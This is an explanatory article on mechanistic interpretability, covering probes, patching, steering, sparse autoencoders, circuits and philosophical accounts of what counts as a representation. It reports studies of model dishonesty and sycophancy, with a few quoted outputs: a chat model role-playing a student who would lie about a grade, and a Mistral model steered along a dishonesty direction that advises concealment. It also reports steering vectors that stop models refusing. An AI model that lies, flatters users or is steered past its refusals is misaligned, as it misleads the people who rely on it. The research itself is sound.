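# What counts as understanding a neural network's learned representations

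## What is a learned representation, and how do researchers examine one?

A learned representation is an internal state of a neural network that researchers take to stand for something, such as the sentiment of a film review, the day of the week or the truth of a sentence. A neural network is a program that turns an input into an output through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. The numbers that govern those steps, called parameters, come from training rather than from a programmer. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers design the training process but almost never know the mechanisms that result from it. The field of mechanistic interpretability tries to describe those mechanisms. Much of its work makes claims about representations, and researchers in the field disagree about what such claims mean and what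 would establish them.

### Activations and the residual stream

While a network processes an input, each of its units takes a numerical value, called its activation. Units are arranged in layers, and the activations of one layer form a vector, or a point in a space with one axis per unit. For a layer with two units, this activation space is a plane. The activation spaces of large language models have thousands of dimensions, but the same geometry applies. Two points can be close together or far apart, a flat boundary can separate one group of points from another, and a researcher can move a point in a chosen direction.

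Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector for each one, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the residual stream. The vector starts as the token's embedding, a list of numbers that the model has learned for that token. Each layer then adds two things to it: the output of an attention block, which brings in information from other tokens, and the output of a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms each token's vector on its own. Leaving aside a rescaling step, the stream after three layers is

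h₃ = h₀ + a₁ + m₁ + a₂ + m₂ + a₃ + m₃,

where h₀ is the embedding and aₖ and mₖ are what the attention block and the MLP of layer k have added.

Because the stream is a sum, information that an early layer adds stays in it until a later layer cancels it, whether or not anything uses it in between. For the same reason, single coordinates of the stream have no special standing. If one rotated the whole space, and rotated the weights that read from it and write to it in the same way, the model would behave exactly as before. Researchers therefore tend to look for directions in activation space along which the strength of some property seems to vary. They use the word "feature" for both the property and the pattern of activations that tracks it.

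### Four operations on a toy network

A hypothetical network with a layer of only two units processes four sentences. A true English sentence produces the activation (2, 1) in that layer, and a true French sentence produces (2, −1). A false English sentence produces (−2, 1), and a false French sentence produces (−2, −1). The first number varies with whether the sentence is true, and the second varies with its language.

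*Probing.* A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on labeled examples to predict a property from activations. A linear probe multiplies each coordinate by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and classifies by the sign of the total. Here, weights of (1, 0) and a constant of zero classify every sentence correctly: both true sentences score 2 and both false ones score −2. A probe that used only the second coordinate, which represents language, would do no better than chance, because each language has one true sentence and one false one. The successful probe's boundary is the vertical line through zero. In a larger space, the boundary would be a hyperplane, and *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) calls the vector perpendicular to it the "truth direction".

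An even simpler way to get such a direction is to subtract the average of the false sentences from the average of the true ones. Here that gives (2, 0) − (−2, 0) = (4, 0), which lies along the same line as the probe's weights. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, did this with LLaMA-2, a family of language models from Meta. They fed the models short statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and found that the activations for true and false statements were visibly separated. Difference-of-means directions classified statements about as well as directions from logistic regression, the usual way to fit a linear probe, and intervening along them had more effect on the models' output.

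*Ablating.* Probing only observes. An intervention changes the activations during a run, and the bluntest intervention is to remove something. Researchers often set an activation to zero or to its average over many inputs, which in the toy network comes to the same thing, since the first coordinate averages zero. The activations (2, 1) and (−2, 1) then both become (0, 1), and no probe of any kind could tell the true English sentence from the false one. Where the direction w to be removed does not lie along an axis, the recipe is to subtract from the activation h its projection onto w:

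h − (h·w / w·w) w.

With h = (2, 1) and w = (4, 0), the fraction is 8/16, so subtracting half of w from h leaves (0, 1), as before.

Activation patching copies an activation from one run of a model into another. *PatchLens* (2026) illustrates it with two prompts, "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The researcher runs the model on the Eiffel Tower prompt and stores its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt to see the normal answer. The researcher then runs the Colosseum prompt again, replacing one activation with its stored counterpart from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer moves from Rome towards Paris, the stored activation carried something that affects which city the model names. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) note in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that the technique is also called causal tracing and interchange intervention, among other names.

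In the toy network, patching from the false English sentence into the true English one turns (2, 1) into (−2, 1), which changes only the truth coordinate. Patching from the false French sentence gives (−2, −1), which also changes the language, so researchers couldn't tell which change caused a new output. They therefore prefer pairs of prompts that differ as little as possible. Marks and Tegmark used a prompt that ended with the claim that Chicago is in Canada, and a second prompt that differed only in replacing Chicago with Toronto. They copied the residual stream from the Toronto run into the Chicago run, one token and one layer at a time, and recorded how far the model's output shifted from FALSE towards TRUE. In the 13-billion-parameter model, three groups of activations mattered: those over the city's name, those over the end of the statement and its full stop, and those at the very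 end of the prompt, just before the model answers. They inferred that the group at the end of the statement probably contains a representation of its truth.

*Steering* means adding a vector to the activations to push the output towards some behaviour. Subtracting the difference of means (4, 0) from (2, 1) gives (−2, 1), the activation of a false English sentence. The researcher chooses how strongly to push. Subtracting a quarter of the vector gives (1, 1), which is still on the true side of the boundary, and subtracting three times the vector gives (−10, 1), which none of the four sentences produces. Steering can create activations that no input would produce, unlike patching, which inserts a vector that the network computed for some input.

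### Sparse autoencoders and circuits

Researchers can use a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to look for features without choosing them in advance, as they must when they train a probe for truth. An SAE is a second, smaller network that researchers train to rewrite activations as sums of a few vectors from a large dictionary. Its encoder turns an activation into a long list of coefficients, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder multiplies each coefficient by the matching dictionary vector and adds the results to approximate the original activation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard training objective, which penalises the squared reconstruction error plus a constant times the sum of the coefficients' sizes. The constant sets how strongly to favour short sums. Other versions keep only the k largest coefficients and set the rest to zero. After training,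 a person or an automated pipeline labels a dictionary entry by looking at the inputs on which it is most active.

The dictionary usually has several times more entries than the space has dimensions because of the superposition hypothesis. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) describes this as the hypothesis that networks represent more features than they have neurons by encoding the features in overlapping combinations of neurons.

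Suppose the toy network's SAE has four dictionary vectors of length one, pointing along the axes: (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). It rewrites (2, 1) as twice the first plus once the third, and the entry (1, 0) is active only on true sentences. A different dictionary, with one vector of length one pointing at each of the four activations, also rewrites them perfectly and needs only one entry for each. Its coefficient for (2, 1) is √5, about 2.24, while the axis dictionary's coefficients add up to 3. The second dictionary therefore scores better on the standard objective, although it has no entry for truth, only entries for combinations such as "true and in English". The features an SAE finds thus depend on the training objective as well as on the network, and Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, warn that SAE features are not a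 unique decomposition of a model's activity.

A circuit is a set of connected components that researchers think carries out one behaviour. Its nodes can be attention heads (the units that run in parallel within an attention block), MLPs or SAE features, and its connections show how information flows between them. The best-known example is the induction circuit, which Elhage and colleagues found in small transformers with two attention layers and no MLPs. Given the sequence A B C A B, the circuit predicts C. A head in the earlier layer copies information about each token to the position after it, so the position of C holds information about B. At the second B, a head in the later layer attends mostly to that position and raises the probability of the token there, C. To check a circuit, researchers ablate it and see whether the behaviour disappears, or they overwrite everything outside it and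 see whether the behaviour remains. Few circuits fully pass both tests. Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variance in behaviour.

### Two networks with the same activations

Nothing so far settles what the toy network does with its two numbers. Give it an output layer that reads only the first coordinate and prints TRUE if it is positive and FALSE if it is negative. That makes it a fact checker. Now take a copy of the same network, with the same activations for the same sentences, and give it an output layer that reads only the second coordinate and prints ENGLISH or FRENCH. That makes it a language detector. Starting each time from the true English sentence, the interventions have these effects:

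| Intervention | Activation | Fact checker | Language detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 1) | TRUE | ENGLISH |
| Ablate the first coordinate | (0, 1) | no verdict | ENGLISH |
| Patch from the false English sentence | (−2, 1) | FALSE | ENGLISH |
| Patch from the false French sentence | (−2, −1) | FALSE | FRENCH |
| Steer by −(4, 0) | (−2, 1) | FALSE | ENGLISH |

The truth probe sees the same activations in both networks, so it is perfectly accurate in both. Only the fact checker uses what the probe finds. *Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (2026) states the general result as a proposition: a probe can recover some state of affairs from a network's activations even when changing that state of affairs would not change the network's output probabilities. The language detector is about the smallest possible example of this.

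Trained networks show the same gap. In *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026), a probe could best read a language model's estimate of its conversation partner's expertise at layer 8, but interventions did not begin to affect the output until near layer 36. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found mismatches in both directions in a vision model that counts objects in images. In the final layer, probes recovered accurate counts from activations that no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, patching flipped the answer although probes could recover little about the count.

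The results of interventions also need careful interpretation. We can be certain that the language detector doesn't use truth because we can inspect its output layer. In a large trained model, an output that stays the same after ablation is much weaker evidence that the model didn't use what was removed. Barez and colleagues caution that the model may hold the same information elsewhere or reach the same answer by another route. An intervention that does change the output can also be hard to interpret. When Marks and Tegmark patched the activation over the city's name, the model's output changed, but that activation probably encodes the city rather than the truth of the statement. Hu and colleagues distinguish causal relevance, which patching can establish, from causal role, which requires further experiments.

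Researchers' terms also differ in whether they require a network to use the information it encodes. Hu and colleagues would call truth "represented" but not used in the language detector. Barez and colleagues reserve "feature" for structures that are both predictive and causally relevant, so by their standard the language detector has no truth feature.

The dispute involves four questions, and the toy network illustrates each. The first is whether an internal state counts as a representation just because a probe can read a property from it, as with truth and the first coordinate, or only if something in the network depends on it. The second is what form representations take. The toy network has truth on a straight axis because we described it that way, and a trained network might arrange a property quite differently. The third is what a representation is about, since a coordinate that is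 high for true sentences may also be high for sentences that are merely familiar or probable. The fourth is what a representation explains. If changing one number turns TRUE into FALSE, it is still an open question how much we then know about how the network reached its answer.

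## Why study representations rather than single neurons and circuits?

To explain a neural network, researchers must first decide which parts of it to describe. Early researchers often chose single neurons, and some of these were interpretable. In networks trained on text, researchers found neurons that tracked quotation marks, brackets or line length, as Barez and colleagues recount. But many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated kinds of input. Sharkey and colleagues report that attention heads are polysemantic too, and they consider whole layers too coarse to use instead. Designers fix the neurons, heads and layers before training starts, and nothing in training guarantees that each will end up with a single function.

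Circuit analysis studies how a network's components work together. Many of its best-known results concern tasks with one-token answers. In indirect object identification, for example, a model reads "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". A researcher can measure success by how much higher the model scores "Mary" than "John", then look for the attention heads that increase the difference.

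Golechha and Dao (2024), in *Challenges in Mechanistically Interpreting Model Representations*, call such behaviours "token-aligned" and object that most capabilities that matter for safety are different. (It first appeared in February 2024 as *Position Paper: Toward New Frameworks for Studying Model Representations*.) Their main example is honesty. In an exchange from *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023), a chat model plays a student who got a D- and has secretly thrown away the teacher's gradebook. Asked what it would tell the teacher if it had to avoid a bad grade, the model answers that it would claim a B+. That claim is a lie only because the prompt mentioned a D-. The same tokens would be true in another story, so no token marks dishonesty the way "Mary" marks the right answer.

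Golechha and Dao therefore propose hidden representations as the unit of analysis. They treat an activation h as a weighted sum of directions,

h = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + wₙdₙ,

where each dᵢ is a direction and wᵢ is its strength on the current input. The toy network's SAE wrote the activation (2, 1) as a sum of this kind. They define a feature of the data as a yes-or-no function of the input, such as whether a text makes a false claim. A behaviour is also a yes-or-no function of the input, such as whether the model will answer it dishonestly. A model would then be a map from features to behaviours, and researchers could study that map without following every neuron.

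The definitions are clear, but the hardest work is applying them. The formula doesn't specify which directions to use, and the two SAE dictionaries for the toy network showed that more than one list of directions can fit. It is also hard to label answers as simply honest or dishonest. Zou and colleagues call a model truthful if it avoids false statements and honest if it asserts what it believes. To label an answer dishonest, a researcher must already know what the model believes, which is the sort of thing the representation was supposed to reveal.

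### Representation engineering

Golechha and Dao build on a programme that began a year earlier, which Zou and colleagues named representation engineering. Zou and colleagues called it "top-down", in contrast to the "bottom-up" work of assembling explanations from neurons and circuits. They took the contrast from neuroscience, where one school explains cognition by connections between individual neurons and another by patterns of activity across populations of neurons. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025) divides the programme into reading, which locates a representation, and control, which changes it to steer the model.

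To read a concept from a model's activations, Zou and colleagues use a template to ask the model how much of the concept each text in a set contains. They record the activation at the last token, just before the model would answer. They pair up the texts, subtract one activation from the other in each pair, and compute the first principal component of the differences, the direction along which the differences vary most. This is the "reading vector", and its dot product with a new activation gives that activation's score for the concept. For a behaviour such as lying, they compare activations from two prompts, one that calls for the behaviour and one that doesn't. Between 5 and 128 examples are usually enough.

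They also set out four kinds of evidence that a direction matters:

- *Correlation*: the direction predicts the concept on new data.
- *Manipulation*: strengthening or suppressing it changes the output.
- *Termination*: removing it damages performance.
- *Recovery*: putting it back after removal restores performance.

Zou and colleagues tested LLaMA-2-Chat on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The usual scoring method takes the answer to which the model assigns the highest probability, and the 70-billion-parameter model got 29.9% right that way. Choosing the answer that scored highest on a truthfulness reading vector, a direction in the model's activations, got between 65.9% and 69.8% right, depending on the texts used to extract the vector. Zou and colleagues concluded that the model often knew the truth and answered against it. However, part of the gain didn't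 require access to activations. When they asked the same model to rate how truthful each answer was, it got 59.2% right. In the 13-billion-parameter model, this prompt scored 50.3%, within the range of the reading vectors (49.6% to 54.2%). The activations clearly held information that the usual scoring missed, but this doesn't show that the model lied.

Zou and colleagues also doubt that circuits could fully explain a network. Their main evidence is that some deep networks keep working after researchers remove entire layers, which suggests that each layer slightly refines a shared representation instead of performing an indispensable step. This counts against explanations in which every component has a unique role, but it doesn't rule out circuits in which one component takes over when another is missing.

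### Injecting dishonesty into Mistral

Golechha and Dao tested how much the tools of circuit analysis could explain about a representation of this kind. In Mistral-7B-Instruct, a chat model with seven billion parameters, they used a linear dishonesty direction for each layer, the same type of object as a reading vector. They added the direction at layer 15 while the model responded to 20 requests, many of them from people with something to confess. The steered model told someone who had cheated on a partner to keep it secret. It told someone who had found money in the street that reporting it to the police was "just a common myth". Some answers made little sense, such as "It's just a lie. I don't have any powers", which it gave to someone who had let slip a secret.

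So the direction changes behaviour, but it may be misnamed. Advising a user to hide something differs from lying to the user, and a direction for secrecy or for bad advice would produce many of the same answers. Golechha and Dao also report 95.05% separation between true and false statements in another model, Llama-2-7B-chat. That is correlational evidence about truth, and it provides little evidence about what the Mistral direction represents.

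They next measured how much the direction directly promotes each token in the vocabulary by multiplying it by the matrix that turns the final activation into token scores. The ten highest-scoring tokens at each layer included "sky", "moon", "grass", "birds" and "trees", with only a few words related to falsehood, such as "fake", "myth" and "nonsense". If the direction makes the model dishonest, it must do so mainly through its effect on later layers.

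To find out which later components matter, they turned to activation patching. This time both runs had the same prompt and differed only in whether the researchers injected the direction. They copied activations from the steered run into the normal run, one component at a time, and measured how much of the steered behaviour returned:

recovery = 1 − D(steered‖patched) / D(steered‖normal).

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and equals zero when they match. Suppose the model can only answer "No" or "Yes", and that "No" has a probability of 90% in the steered run and 20% in the normal run. With natural logarithms, the divergence between them is

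0.9 × ln(0.9/0.2) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.8) ≈ 1.15.

If patching one component raises "No" from 20% to 30%, the divergence from the steered run falls from 1.15 to 0.79, and recovery is 1 − 0.79/1.15, or about 31%. Recovery would be 0% if the patch did nothing, 100% if it completely restored the steered run's output, and negative if it lowered "No" below 20%.

Many attention heads contributed to the steered behaviour, but each contributed little, and very few mattered consistently across the 20 requests. Golechha and Dao also patched two components at once, using whole attention and MLP layers to save computation. The joint effect was larger than the sum of the two separate effects, and layer 16, which comes directly after the injection, stood out in combination with many others. In the example with "No" and "Yes", if two components each raised "No" from 20% to 30%, and their effects on the log-odds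 added up, together they would raise it to about 42%. This is a recovery of 56%, less than twice the 31% that each achieves alone. The arithmetic is less exact with a full vocabulary, but a joint effect larger than the sum suggests that the components depend on one another.

The architecture makes it likely that a direction's effect depends on the rest of the representation. An MLP in Mistral multiplies two transformed copies of its input, one of which has passed through a nonlinear function. If we add a direction d to an input r, the MLP's response doesn't split into a response to r and a response to d, just as (r + d)² isn't r² + d². In an attention head, adding d only adds a fixed transformation of d to the output, as long as the head keeps attending to the same tokens, so researchers can study the effects of r and d separately.

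Golechha and Dao conclude that injected directions do not act through sparse circuits, and that patching is therefore harder and less helpful for representations. Their data, from twenty prompts, one model and one point of injection, support only the weaker claim that patching components one at a time found no short list of components in this case. As they acknowledge, backup components would also make each individual effect small. Ruling that out would require patching larger groups, and the 64 attention and MLP layers in a 32-layer model form 2,016 pairs and 41,664 triples. The recovery metric is another reason for doubt, because it counts restoring any aspect of the steered output as recovery, including its incoherence. They chose it because it covers every token rather than only the top one, but say they are unsure whether it is principled.

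### Finding circuits for a direction

Two studies from 2026 returned to the problem with better methods. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, studied vectors that make chat models refuse requests or stop refusing them. They used gradients to estimate the effect of patching each connection between components, instead of patching every one. They also dropped the restriction to one token. At every position in a steered answer, they compared the steered model's preferred next token with the unsteered model's, skipped the positions where the two agreed, and averaged the scores over the rest.

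In three models, about 10% of the connections after the point where a steering vector was injected were enough to recover 85% of its effect. Randomly chosen circuits twice that size recovered less than 10%. Three vectors made by different methods pointed in rather different directions but worked through largely the same connections. So a direction can act through an identifiable part of a network, even when the behaviour is spread over a whole answer. But in the largest model, Qwen 3 8B, the circuit still has about 16,100 connections, far too many for anyone to read as an algorithm.

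Cheng and colleagues also used the fact that attention treats an added direction separately. When they froze which tokens each head attended to, steering lost only 8.83% of its effect on average, so the vector acted mostly through the information that heads pass on. They could then decode the vector after each head had transformed it. In Gemma 2 2B, one vector decoded directly to fragments such as "httphttps", but after one head transformed it, it decoded to "prohibition" and "forbidding". The "sky" and "moon" that Golechha and Dao found may therefore reflect where they looked. Cheng and colleagues tested only refusal, so confirming this would require repeating the analysis for dishonesty.

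Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026), in *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, point out that the circuit that carries an injected vector to the output may not be the one that produces the behaviour when nothing is injected. The same problem applies to Golechha and Dao's patching, which traced how an injected direction spreads, not how Mistral normally comes to be dishonest. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu found this less of a problem for refusal in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. After they disabled a circuit that feeds the refusal direction, restoring the activation along that direction alone recovered 94.2% of the lost refusal signal.

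The results were different for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. A circuit of 2,998 connections carried 91.63% of the effect of steering. But when ordinary instructions made the model sycophantic, even a circuit of 99,979 connections recovered only 76.8% of the difference. Swapping in the sycophancy coordinate from a non-sycophantic run removed 29.73% of the model's shift towards sycophantic answers, while swapping everything except that coordinate removed 48.51%. Of the two traits, sycophancy is surely closer to dishonesty. A single direction can control behaviour of that kind well and still leave out most of what the model does to produce it.

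### Choosing a level of explanation

Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024), in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, think that the choice between top-down and bottom-up work is the wrong one to make. Both kinds of study tend to stop once they have located something with a causal effect, without saying what it does. They mention research on GPT models in which locating a fact in certain MLP layers turned out to be a poor guide to editing it. A full explanation, in their view, has four levels, which they adapt from the vision scientists David Marr and Tomaso Poggio. Their running example is a model that completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris":

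1. *The task.* Given a subject (France) and a relation (capital), return the attribute that completes the fact.
2. *The algorithm.* Raise the scores of attributes associated with France, of those associated with capitals, and of those associated with both; combine the scores; choose the highest.
3. *The primitive operations.* Raise the scores by means of a memory of paired vectors, in which one vector detects a pattern in the input and its partner releases the associated information.
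4. *The implementation.* The MLP layers, or possibly the attention layers, hold these pairs.

Each level of analysis constrains the others. An algorithm that MLP layers couldn't run is a poor candidate explanation, and identifying a component explains little until someone works out which step of the algorithm it performs. Vilas and colleagues also ask for "severe tests", experiments that a proposed mechanism would probably fail if it were wrong.

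The work on dishonesty leaves large gaps in this list. Golechha and Dao's yes-or-no functions are a first attempt at the task level, and their direction and patching results belong to the implementation level. The work lacks an algorithm between the two, meaning a proposed sequence of steps by which a model compares what it represents as true with what it is about to write. Studying representations instead of circuits does not supply one. Bottom-up work also depends on prior assumptions, even though it starts with small parts, because researchers must choose which parts to study and which behaviours to test. Vilas and colleagues point to neuroscience, where exhaustive maps of the brain's connections produced less insight into cognition than their supporters had promised.

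Several technical objections raised in 2024 are now weaker. Golechha and Dao considered the search for features hard because of superposition, but Barez and colleagues report that by mid-2024 SAEs could extract features from models with billions of parameters. The same review covers transcoders, sparse networks that approximate an MLP's mapping from input to output and so offer a way around the nonlinear function that had blocked the analysis. Researchers can now use attribution graphs to trace features through a model, and Cheng and colleagues have shown how to patch across many tokens. Sharkey and colleagues treat the two programmes as complementary, with one starting from components and looking for their roles, and the other starting from roles and looking for components that fill them.

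The complaint about easy tasks has held up better. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) observes that most successful explanations still come from narrow tasks with fixed inputs. *Perturbation* (2026) calls finding representations in language models an open problem, partly because a method can impose structure that the model doesn't use. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) similarly warns that explanations can reflect a researcher's story more than the network's computation. Changing the unit of analysis doesn't prevent this, because a researcher can mislabel a direction as easily as a circuit. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) leaves open whether a network has a single correct decomposition. If it has several, a direction may be the right unit for monitoring a model and a circuit for explaining how the model reaches a particular answer.

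## When does an internal state count as a representation?

Machine learning researchers often call any vector of activations a representation of the input that produced it. Philosophers usually ask for more. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, explain that in philosophy a state must track some feature of the world and play the right kind of role in the system. Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024), in *Representation with a Capital 'r'*, use lowercase "representation" for a mere encoding and capitalized "Representation" for a state that the system uses. In a panel discussion that The Transmitter (2025) published, the philosopher Rosa Cao said that researchers should be allowed to keep the looser sense, and that the only bad part was equivocating between the senses and "pretending like we have an explanation when we don't".

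### Information, usability and use

A group of philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists has sorted the definitions by how much they require. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, distinguish four aspects of an internal state:

- *Information*: the state depends statistically on some feature of the world.
- *Usefulness*: the information is relevant to the system's goals.
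- *Usable format*: other parts of the system could extract the information.
- *Actual use*: the state affects what the system does next.

A state can have some of these without the others. The signals leaving the retina contain useful information about which objects are in view, but extracting it from that format takes a lot of further processing. A rat looking for food in a maze may encode the texture of the walls in a usable format, but this information is useless unless the rat tries to climb out.

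Baker and colleagues build three levels from these aspects. At Level 1, a representation is any internal state that carries information about something. By this definition, a network's hidden layers represent its input, and a person's heart rate represents how excited they are. The definition lets researchers compare encodings without first settling a philosophical argument. They can ask, for example, whether a layer keeps everything in the input that matters for a task and discards the rest.

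But Level 1 doesn't allow for misrepresentation. People who put on prism glasses that flip the image entering their eyes at first reach for things on the wrong side. We would naturally say that their visual system misrepresents where things are, even though it carries as much information about the scene as before.

Level 1 also leaves open what a state represents. Landau and Keren illustrate this with an example from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose an internal state responds to dogs, but also to horses in poor light. It might represent dogs, in which case its response to a horse is an error, or it might represent "dog or badly lit horse", in which case neither response is an error. Fodor called this the disjunction problem, and measuring information makes it worse by favoring the second reading. Suppose 45 of 100 pictures show dogs, 5 show badly lit horses and 50 show neither, and the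 state is active for exactly the dogs and the horses. It then carries 1 bit of information about whether a picture shows a dog or a badly lit horse, but only about 0.76 bits about whether it shows a dog.

At Level 2, a representation must carry useful information, have a usable format, or both. The usual test is a linear probe, which assumes a task (whatever the probe learns to predict) and a format (whatever a linear readout can extract). Level 2 helps explain what a network's intermediate layers achieve. Processing can't add information about the input, but it can make information easier to extract, so a later layer can represent an object that earlier layers encoded only in a form that was hard to use.

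Level 2 also allows some responses to count as errors. People often see faces in electrical outlets. If a brain region responds to outlets as it does to faces, then at Level 1 it represents "face or outlet". If the region's task is to identify other people, its response to the outlet counts as a mistake at Level 2. But researchers choose the task and the decoder, and Level 2 offers no way to settle disagreements about those choices. It also counts states as representations even if they affect nothing.

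At Level 3, the system must actually use the state. Suppose someone watches a field of moving dots and judges which way it is drifting overall. Many parts of the nervous system carry information about the motion of individual dots, but only those that influence the judgement count as representing motion at this level. Level 3 can therefore explain how a system actually performs a task, not just how it could, as at Level 2. It can also explain particular errors. If a robot hand closes on empty space, the faulty state is the one that made the hand close, as it would have if an object were there.

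Baker and colleagues describe two limits of Level 3. It shows that a state has a causal effect, but not what the state is about. Researchers have known for decades that a region of the frog's brain drives it to snap at prey, but they still debate whether activity there represents something like "frog food" or "small moving objects". Level 3 also excludes states that will only have an effect later. For example, someone who has memorised a foreign phrase by its sound can't use it yet, but will be able to once they learn the language.

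They therefore insist that the levels suit different research and that the later ones are no more correct than the earlier ones. In an informal poll at a 2024 conference, they asked visitors to their poster which level they thought about representations at and which level they published at. The answers varied widely, but nobody published at a higher level than they thought at. The sample was small, but the result fits a familiar pattern in which researchers have in mind a network's use of information but report evidence that the information is present.

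Researchers can define "representation" in different ways, but we should be stricter about the explanations they base on it. "The model answered FALSE because it represented the sentence as false" is a claim that the model used the representation to produce its answer, whichever definition its author prefers.

### Harding's three criteria and how to test them

The philosopher Jacqueline Harding starts from explanations of this kind in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023). In her main hypothetical example, an early transformer called BERT has learned to classify sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical, but it wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room". A researcher suggests that it has mistaken the noun "waltzes" for a verb. To check this, we need to know what it would mean for BERT to represent a word as a verb, and to do so wrongly.

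Harding takes three conditions that many philosophers accept and turns each into an experiment. The activations that a network produces across a task represent a property if:

1. they carry information about the property (*information*);
2. the network uses that information to perform the task (*use*);
3. an activation could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property for some input (*misrepresentation*).

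**Information.** A probe that predicts the property well on new inputs is enough to satisfy the first condition. The amount of information that activations h carry about a property Z is

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h),

where H(Z) is the uncertainty about Z before seeing the activations and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. A probe's expected prediction loss can never be lower than H(Z | h), so a small loss guarantees a large amount of information. In the toy network, half of the sentences are true, so there is 1 bit of uncertainty about truth. A probe with a loss of 0.2 bits would show that the activations carry at least 0.8 bits.

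**Use.** Here the researcher removes the information and sees whether performance suffers. The difficulty is that nobody knows how the later layers read the property, so nobody knows exactly what to remove. Harding uses probes as stand-ins for the later layers. She considers every successful probe that could plausibly resemble their way of reading the property, and suggests, as a rule that evidence could overturn, that these probes should be linear and no larger than necessary. An "ablate" intervention a must then meet two conditions:

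- For every such probe g, it makes the prediction less certain: H(g(a(h))) > H(g(h)).
- For every other property, it leaves the predictions of the corresponding probes approximately unchanged.

In the toy network, a logistic probe with weights (1, 0) gives the true English sentence (2, 1) an 88% chance of being true. Setting the first coordinate to zero lowers this to 50% and raises the prediction's uncertainty from about 0.53 bits to 1 bit. The output of a language probe that reads only the second coordinate doesn't change. As before, zeroing the first coordinate stops only the fact checker from giving its answer, so only the fact checker used the information.

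The output must also get worse "in an expected way". Suppose a model continues "the man with the children" and gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If removing information about grammatical number changes this to 50% each, the model probably used that information. If the model instead gives "was" 99% and "were" 1%, its predictions may be worse, but it still favors the singular verb, so the intervention has probably disturbed something else, such as tense.

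**Misrepresentation.** To test the third condition, the researcher looks at inputs on which the network fails. A "correct" intervention moves every plausible probe's predictions closer to the true answer, again without disturbing other properties. If the output then improves in an expected way, the original activation misrepresented the property. In the "waltzes" example, the researcher would change the activation until the probes classified "waltzes" as a noun. If the proposed explanation is right, BERT should then give a higher probability that the sentence is grammatical.

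No experiment can check every plausible probe or ensure that an intervention leaves every other property unchanged. Harding treats the tests as an ideal that real experiments approximate. A researcher can train several probes, control for the properties that appear in rival explanations, and compare the intervention with random changes of the same size. Properties that usually occur together are especially hard to separate, and Harding allows that it may sometimes be indeterminate which of them a network represents. She presents the criteria as building blocks for a theory, not as strictly necessary and sufficient conditions.

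### Yetman's alternative

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, agrees with much of this but leaves out misrepresentation and the reference to a task. On his account, an internal state R of a system represents a feature z if it meets four conditions:

- *Information*: R carries information about z.
- *Exploitability*: the system can use that information in a way that fits its content.
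- *Behaviour*: using it enables behaviour related to z that is robust, meaning that it survives small changes in circumstances.
- *Role*: R is part of the mechanism that causes the behaviour.

Yetman illustrates the conditions with a map of Toronto. Someone who navigates with the map exploits its information about the streets, but someone who uses it to soak up spilled milk doesn't. The map also carries information about the ink available at the factory, but it doesn't represent the ink to a traveller whose behaviour has nothing to do with ink. The four conditions are together sufficient, but Yetman doesn't claim that they are necessary, so a state that fails one of them may still be a representation.

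Yetman argues that our explanations would be less general if we could only say that a state represents a feature relative to a particular task. A map of Toronto, for example, explains why its owner can get from Union Station to the Eaton Centre, and also why they can get from anywhere in the city to anywhere else. Yetman doesn't think this limitation is a serious fault in Harding's account, given that she designed it for particular applications, but he wants to avoid it in a general account.

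Yetman rejects the misrepresentation condition as a criterion for deciding whether something is a representation. He argues that a representation's accuracy does not by itself explain success or failure. A traveller who holds an accurate map the wrong way round will reliably get lost, while a map that shows only the highways correctly will serve a driver who uses only highways. In both cases, the outcome depends on the map together with how the person uses it.

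Harding could answer both arguments, though the replies here are ours. The traveller with the upside-down map is a problem for the view that misrepresentation explains every failure. Harding came close to this view in the first version of her paper, where she wrote that it is "precisely misrepresentation which explains its failure on a particular input". In the later version she calls misrepresentation one source of failure, and her criterion requires only that misrepresentation be possible.

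Her test can also distinguish an error in the representation from an error in how later layers read it. Suppose we reverse the fact checker's output layer so that it prints FALSE when the first coordinate is positive. It now labels the true English sentence FALSE. But the probes already classify that sentence as true, and pushing the activation further in the true direction only strengthens the wrong answer. Since the correct intervention fails to improve the output, the fault is not in the representation. Baker and colleagues call this kind of failure "misuse" and apply the term to a person wearing prism glasses. The reply depends on treating the probes as the standard for what the activation means. Someone who thinks that meaning depends entirely on how later layers read the activation could say that a positive coordinate means "false" in the reversed network.

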